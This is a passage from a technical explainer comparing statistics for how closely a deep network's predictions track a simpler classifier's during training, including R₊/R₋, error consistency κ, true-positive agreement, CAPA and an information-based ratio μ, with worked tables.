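The closest relative of the 2019 experiments appeared in the same year. Mangalam and Prabhu (2019), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?*, fully trained a conventional machine-learning model and then compared a deep network with it after every training step. They sorted the test examples by whether each of the two was right. In terms of the fractions a, b, c and d from the formula for μ, with the shallow model in place of L, they tracked

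R₊ = a/(a + c) and R₋ = b/(b + d).

R₊ is the network's accuracy on the examples the shallow model gets right, and R₋ is its accuracy on the ones the shallow model gets wrong. The paper's main result concerns the ratio R₊/R₋.

The shallow models were a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which classifies an input by its similarity to selected training examples, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The deep networks were a 2-layer convolutional network for MNIST, a 121-layer DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a 101-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with 100 classes. In every combination, the ratio started at 1 because an untrained network performs equally well on both sets. It then rose to a sharp peak, sometimes within the first fifth of an epoch, and fell slowly to a final value above 1.

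Mangalam and Prabhu point out two other shapes the curve could have taken. A flat line at 1 would have meant that the shallow model's successes were unrelated to the network's. A steady rise with no peak would have meant that the examples the shallow model gets right are easier for the network to learn, but that the network learns them at the same time as the others. The early peak is therefore good evidence that the network learns most of the shallow-learnable examples first.

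The slow fall afterwards is less informative. R₊ cannot exceed 1, so the ratio has to fall as R₋ grows, and a perfect network has a ratio of exactly 1. A final value above 1 also doesn't require any special link between the two models. In the earlier example, two 75% classifiers both get the easy half of the photographs right and guess independently on the rest, which gives a ratio of 1.67.

Nakkiran and colleagues describe Mangalam and Prabhu's work as concurrent and the most similar to their own. They say that Mangalam and Prabhu study the complexity of examples, while they themselves study the complexity of the learned function. For the first claim, a more important difference is that neither of the shallow models is linear. The peak shows that networks start with what simpler models can learn, which is compatible with a linear phase but does not test for one.

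The deep network, though far more accurate overall, still misclassified some test images at the end of training that the shallow model got right. Mangalam and Prabhu report such images for all the datasets in their abstract, but make an exception for MNIST in their conference slides.

### Error consistency

R₊/R₋ has no fixed upper limit, which makes values from different tasks hard to compare. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a measure with a fixed scale, called error consistency. The observed overlap is the fraction of examples on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, a + d. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is

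expected = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Error consistency is the share of the possible excess that actually occurs:

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

The formula is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between human raters, applied to whether each answer is right. κ is 1 if the two classifiers err on exactly the same inputs, 0 if their errors overlap as much as independent errors would, and negative if they overlap less. It is 0 exactly when R₊ = R₋.

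Geirhos and colleagues designed the measure to compare convolutional networks with people. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and a 50-layer ResNet. Networks resembled each other much more, with a κ of 0.793 between a 121-layer DenseNet and an 18-layer ResNet on line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and networks very likely use different strategies. They also explain that high agreement would not show that two systems use the same strategy, since two sorting programs can return identical lists by different methods. Likewise, a high explained ratio does not show that a network uses the same strategy as a linear classifier.

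For several years, papers often reported κ without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues compute them by resampling the test examples, much like the paired bootstrap for μ. With 400 examples and a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed a comparison of 52 models with human observers, people still agreed more with each other than with the models, but they could not distinguish any model from its neighbours in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 examples per classifier and accuracies around 75%, no higher than 90%.

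The CIFAR-10 test set is well above that minimum, and κ can be more precise there than the explained ratio. In the earlier example, a network and a linear classifier each reach 58% accuracy on 10,000 images and disagree on 2,000. The explained ratio is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.04. κ is 0.59, with a standard error of about 0.008 by a large-sample calculation. The explained ratio is noisier because it depends on how far each accuracy is above 50%. Here that gap is only 8 points, so a small sampling error in either accuracy is a large part of it.

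Klein and colleagues also interpret κ as the share of examples on which one classifier copies another's response. This assumes that the two are equally accurate, that the copied examples are chosen at random, and that the copying classifier answers independently on the rest. The interpretation suits T0, when the network and L perform equally well. At other times their accuracies, p and q, differ, and κ cannot reach 1 because the overlap cannot exceed 1 − |p − q|. For a network with 90% accuracy and a linear classifier with 75%, the highest possible κ is 0.5.

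### Agreement across many networks

Hacohen and colleagues compare whole groups of networks instead of pairs. They train N networks of the same design from different random starting weights and, after e epochs, compute for each example (x, y)

TPa(x, y) = (number of networks that label x as y)/N.

True-positive agreement is the average accuracy of many networks on one example, whereas ordinary accuracy is an average over many examples for one network. "Positive" here means "correctly classified". A separate agreement score is the largest fraction of the networks that choose the same label for an example, whether or not that label is correct.

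After 27 ResNets with 50 layers had trained on ImageNet for a few epochs, TPa clustered near 0 and near 1, meaning that nearly all the networks got a given image right or nearly all got it wrong. If the networks had learned independently, TPa would have clustered around their average accuracy. As training continued, images moved from the lower cluster to the upper one. Averaging TPa over all the epochs gives each image a score for how early networks learn it. These scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two separate groups of the ResNets, and 0.87 between the ResNets and AlexNet, an older and much less accurate design.

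There is a simple relation between this result and error consistency. For a large group of networks that all have accuracy α, the average κ between two members is

κ = (variance of TPa across examples)/(α(1 − α)).

The denominator is the largest possible variance, which occurs when every TPa is 0 or 1. The two piles that Hacohen and colleagues observed therefore also show that κ between networks is high.

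One experiment by Hacohen and colleagues bears directly on the first claim of Nakkiran and colleagues. They replaced every nonlinear operation in a convolutional network with a linear one and trained 100 copies on a set of small-mammal photographs. The linear networks averaged 43% accuracy and the original ones 56%. Early in training, when the two kinds were equally accurate, they got roughly the same images right. The nonlinear networks then learned to classify images that stayed hard for the linear ones. Unlike the 2019 μ curves, this experiment makes the comparison with linear classifiers on a task with more than two classes. It is a weaker test in one respect, because the linear networks are only partly trained in the early comparisons, whereas the first claim requires one fixed L to explain every step up to T0.

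The shared order disappeared on artificial images of striped patches and on a task of separating two heavily overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points. On the clouds, the networks behaved almost as if they were independent. If they were nearly independent, no single linear classifier could explain all of them well at T0, because networks that each closely match L must also resemble one another.

Hacohen and colleagues also found no shared order on images with random labels. In *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) did find agreement on random labels, but they use "true-positive agreement" for a different quantity. They train K networks and, for each epoch, divide the number of examples that all K get right by the number that at least one gets right. For two networks this is a/(a + b + c). The result is a single number for the whole dataset. Adding a network can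 lower this number but never raise it, because the numerator cannot grow and the denominator cannot shrink.

Some agreement of this kind is unavoidable when networks are accurate. Pliushch and colleagues give the lower bound

1 − min(sum of the K error rates, 1).

The lower bound on agreement is 50% for five networks with 90% accuracy and zero for five with 80%. Agreement above this bound is weak evidence of a shared order, because independent networks exceed it too. Five independent networks with 80% accuracy would all be right on 33% of examples. Pliushch and colleagues therefore also compare their results with the product of the accuracies, and agreement on the true labels exceeds that as well. The product is a share of all examples, while their measure is a share of those that at least one network gets right. The difference is tiny for five fairly accurate networks, but for two independent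 networks with 50% accuracy, the product is 25% and the measure would be 33%.

The disagreement about random labels could come from the measures or from the training settings, which also differed. Computing κ between pairs of networks in both experiments would help determine which. Pliushch and colleagues avoid kappa statistics because kappa handles only two classifiers at a time and tends to be low when one outcome, such as being wrong early in training, is much more common than the other. Averaging over pairs deals with the first problem. The second is a reason to report the accuracies next to κ.

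### Probabilities and different wrong answers

On a task with more than two classes, two classifiers can make different mistakes on the same input. For example, one may label a cat as a dog while the other labels it as a frog. Error consistency counts this as overlap, and it doesn't account for how confident the classifiers are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes confidence into account.

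CAPA keeps the form of κ but redefines its two ingredients. Let p₁(i) and p₂(i) be the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to class i for a given example. The observed agreement is the average over examples of

Σ p₁(i) p₂(i),

which is the chance that the two would give the same label if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. For the expected agreement, let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the classifiers assign to the correct class. With C classes,

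expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)/(C − 1).

The division by C − 1 reflects the assumption that independent classifiers spread their wrong answers evenly over the other classes.

CAPA can also be used with plain labels by giving the predicted class probability 1 and the others 0. If two ten-class networks are right on the same half of the images and wrong on the other half, where their answers always differ, their error consistency is 1 but their CAPA is only 0.31. Goel and colleagues show that with two classes, this version of CAPA equals error consistency.

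In its full form, CAPA depends on confidence as well as similarity. Goel and colleagues prove that it always stays below 1 when the probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1, even for two identical models. For example, if two identical binary networks are right 75% of the time and always assign probability 0.75 to the label they choose, the observed agreement is 0.625, the expected agreement is 0.531, and CAPA is only 0.20. Early in training, when networks are unsure of almost everything, CAPA would be low between a network and its own copy, and it would rise later just because confidence rises. The version with plain labels is therefore safer for tracking a network from its first steps.

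### From agreement to μ

Return to a balanced binary task with errors unrelated to class. Two wrong answers are then the same answer, so the observed overlap is simply the agreement A. The fractions a, b, c and d add up to 1, so three numbers determine all four. The two accuracies and A are enough. With p for the network's accuracy and q for the linear classifier's,

a = (p + q − 1 + A)/2

b = (1 − A + p − q)/2

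c = (1 − A + q − p)/2

d = (1 + A − p − q)/2.

These fractions determine all the pairwise measures for plain labels, including μ, κ, R₊ and R₋. The accuracies and κ are therefore enough to compute μ.

At T0 the two accuracies are equal. Writing α for both, the formula for μ simplifies to

μ = 2[1 − h(α)] − A[1 − h(½ + (α − ½)/A)].

The second term, the information in both labels together, shrinks as A grows. So among candidate linear classifiers with equal accuracy, μ and κ both rise with agreement and rank the classifiers in the same order.

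When accuracy is near 50%, the relation becomes very simple. For small x,

1 − h(½ + x) ≈ 2x²/ln 2.

The information in one label is then proportional to (α − ½)², and the information in the pair is the same quantity divided by A. Hence

explained ratio ≈ 2 − 1/A.

The ratio is 1 when the classifiers always agree, 0 when they agree on half the examples, and negative when they agree on fewer. Since κ is about 2A − 1 at this accuracy, the ratio is about 2κ/(1 + κ).

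On the alphabetical task, Nakkiran and colleagues report an explained ratio of 0.74 at 58% accuracy. The approximation gives A = 1/1.26, or 79.4%, and the exact formula gives 79.6%. So the network and the linear classifier probably gave the same label to just under 80% of the images, compared with the 51% expected if their errors were independent. The next table shows the same calculation for all four tasks in the 2019 paper. The accuracies and explained ratios come from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from them, assuming balanced labels and errors unrelated to class.

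| Task | Accuracy at T0 | Explained ratio | A | A by chance | κ | R₊ | R₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87% | 0.79 | 87% | 77% | 0.43 | 93% | 50% |
| Animals against objects | 75% | 0.80 | 85% | 63% | 0.60 | 90% | 30% |
| First five against last five | 58% | 0.74 | 80% | 51% | 0.58 | 82% | 24% |
| Sinusoid | 80% | 0.74 | 83% | 68% | 0.46 | 89% | 43% |

MNIST has the highest agreement but the lowest κ. The sinusoid task ranks third by κ, and the two CIFAR-10 tasks are close together at the top. The explained ratio shows the same pattern after correction for the null model, so MNIST's low position does not depend on one particular way of correcting for chance. The two measures are not independent evidence, however, because both are calculated from the same ratios.

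The last column restates the overlap in errors from the comparison with the null model, but it allows a stricter test than independence. On a binary task, a coin flip would correct half of the linear classifier's mistakes. On the two CIFAR-10 tasks, the network at T0 corrects only 24% to 30% of them, so it usually repeats the linear classifier's wrong answer. The images must mislead both classifiers in the same direction, because images that were merely hard enough to force a guess could not produce this result. That favours a shared rule, although a bird photographed against the sky may look like an airplane to many kinds of classifier, not just linear ones. On the alphabetical task, some repetition is also built in, because Nakkiran and colleagues fitted L to the network's own labels. On MNIST, the network corrects about half of the mistakes, so there is no sign that it shares the linear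 classifier's errors in particular, beyond the tendency of both to be right.

### Where the measures part

Away from T0, the network and the linear classifier differ in accuracy, and the measures can move in opposite directions. The table compares six networks with a linear classifier that is right 75% of the time. The values are calculated for a balanced binary task, assuming errors are unrelated to class.

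| Network | Accuracy | A | κ | R₊ | R₋ | μ | Explained ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of L with a random 40% of labels flipped | 55% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 60% | 40% | 0.007 | 1 |
| Copy of L with a random 20% of labels flipped | 65% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 80% | 20% | 0.066 | 1 |
| Right only where L is right | 65% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 87% | 0% | 0.022 | 0.33 |
| Disagrees with L at random | 90% | 0.8125 | 0.375 | 98% | 68% | 0.189 | 0.36 |
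| Right wherever L is right | 90% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 100% | 60% | 0.164 | 0.31 |
| Always the opposite of L | 25% | 0 | −0.60 | 0% | 100% | 0.189 | 1 |

The two noisy copies have very different agreement with L but the same explained ratio. The network that always gives the opposite label has zero agreement and is also fully explained. Either κ or R₊ is enough to detect that case, which is a practical reason to compute them alongside μ.

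The measures conflict more sharply in the third row. L correctly labels every photograph that this network gets right. R₋ is zero, so by Mangalam and Prabhu's measure the network follows the shallow model as closely as possible, and κ is as high as the two accuracies allow. Yet L explains only a third of the network's performance. The network disagrees with L on 10% of the photographs, and L is right on all of them. Someone who already has L's label can therefore be certain it is correct whenever the network disagrees, and μ counts this as information that the linear classifier lacks.

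The 90% networks show the same conflict after T0. Raising the agreement from 0.8125 to 0.85 raises κ from 0.375 to 0.5 but lowers μ from 0.189 to 0.164 bits. With fixed accuracies, κ is highest when all of the better classifier's errors are also errors of the worse one. μ is highest when the worse classifier is a noisy copy of the better one, which happens at

A = (p + q − 1)/(2p − 1),

where p is now the accuracy of the better classifier. The two conditions coincide only when the accuracies are equal.

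This makes κ a poor test of the second claim, that the network retains what it learned from L. Klein and colleagues prove that a perfect network has κ = 0 with every imperfect classifier. Its μ, however, reaches the maximum, I(L;Y). A fall in κ late in training therefore does not show that the network has lost anything it learned from L. R₊ measures retention more directly.

### Class-dependent errors and more classes

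The translation between A and μ fails when errors depend on the class. In the earlier example, the network and linear classifier are each 75% accurate and never wrong on the same photograph, so their agreement A is 0.5 and κ is −0.33. If their errors are spread evenly over animals and objects, μ is −0.123 bits and the explained ratio is −0.65. If instead the network errs only on half of the animals and the linear classifier only on half of the objects, μ is +0.123 bits and the explained ratio is 0.39. The accuracies, A, κ, R₊ and R₋ are the same in both cases.

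μ changes because the type of error is informative. When this network outputs "animal" it is always right, so it supplies 0.311 bits instead of 0.189, and the same holds for the linear classifier when it outputs "object". The pair still supplies 0.5 bits together, so more of what each supplies alone overlaps. Measures that record only right and wrong cannot register this. One can detect the problem by making the two-by-two table separately for each class. If the tables differ much, the formulas above do not apply, and μ has to come from the eight counts.

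With more than two classes, even a single classifier's accuracy does not determine how much information it supplies. A ten-class classifier that is right half the time supplies 0.74 bits if it spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. It supplies 2.32 bits if it confuses classes only in fixed pairs, such as cats with dogs, because its answer then always narrows the possibilities to two. Neither κ nor CAPA would reveal that difference, but both are much easier to estimate than μ on such tasks because they do not require a thousand cells for ten classes.

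### Which measure to report

| Measure | Question | Data needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₊ and R₋ | How accurate is the network where the simpler model is right, and where it is wrong? | Right or wrong for both classifiers | Shared difficulty alone makes R₊ exceed R₋ |
| Agreement A | How often do two classifiers give the same label? | Both sets of predictions, without true labels | Rises with accuracy even when errors are independent |
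| True-positive agreement, per example | Which examples do networks of one design learn first? | Many trained networks | Ignores agreement on wrong answers |
| True-positive agreement, per epoch | Of the examples that any network gets right, how many do all get right? | Several trained networks | Depends on the number of networks and their accuracy |
| Error consistency κ | Do two classifiers make the same errors more often than their accuracies imply? | Right or wrong for both classifiers | Cannot be high when accuracies differ greatly |
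| CAPA | Do two classifiers give similar answers, allowing for chance and confidence? | Class probabilities and true labels | Low for unsure classifiers, even identical ones |
| μ and the explained ratio | How much of the network's information about the label does L account for? | F, L and Y for each example | Noisy near chance and hard to estimate with many classes |

For the first claim, the explained ratio is the most direct measure, since none of the others distinguishes a noisy copy of L from a network with some knowledge of its own. κ at T0 is useful alongside it because it accounts for chance and is more precise on hard tasks. For the second claim, R₊ should be reported with μ.

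Experimenters don't need to choose a measure in advance if they record the eight counts at each checkpoint. On a binary task, these counts determine every pairwise measure for plain labels, without any assumption about balance or symmetry. Nakkiran and colleagues published explained ratios but not these counts, so the agreement figures above rely on assumptions about the classifiers' errors. Releasing the predicted labels for each test image at each checkpoint would be better still, because they are needed to compute true-positive agreement across many networks and to check whether a network keeps getting the same images right. For 10,000 test images and two classes, these labels take up about a kilobyte per checkpoint.
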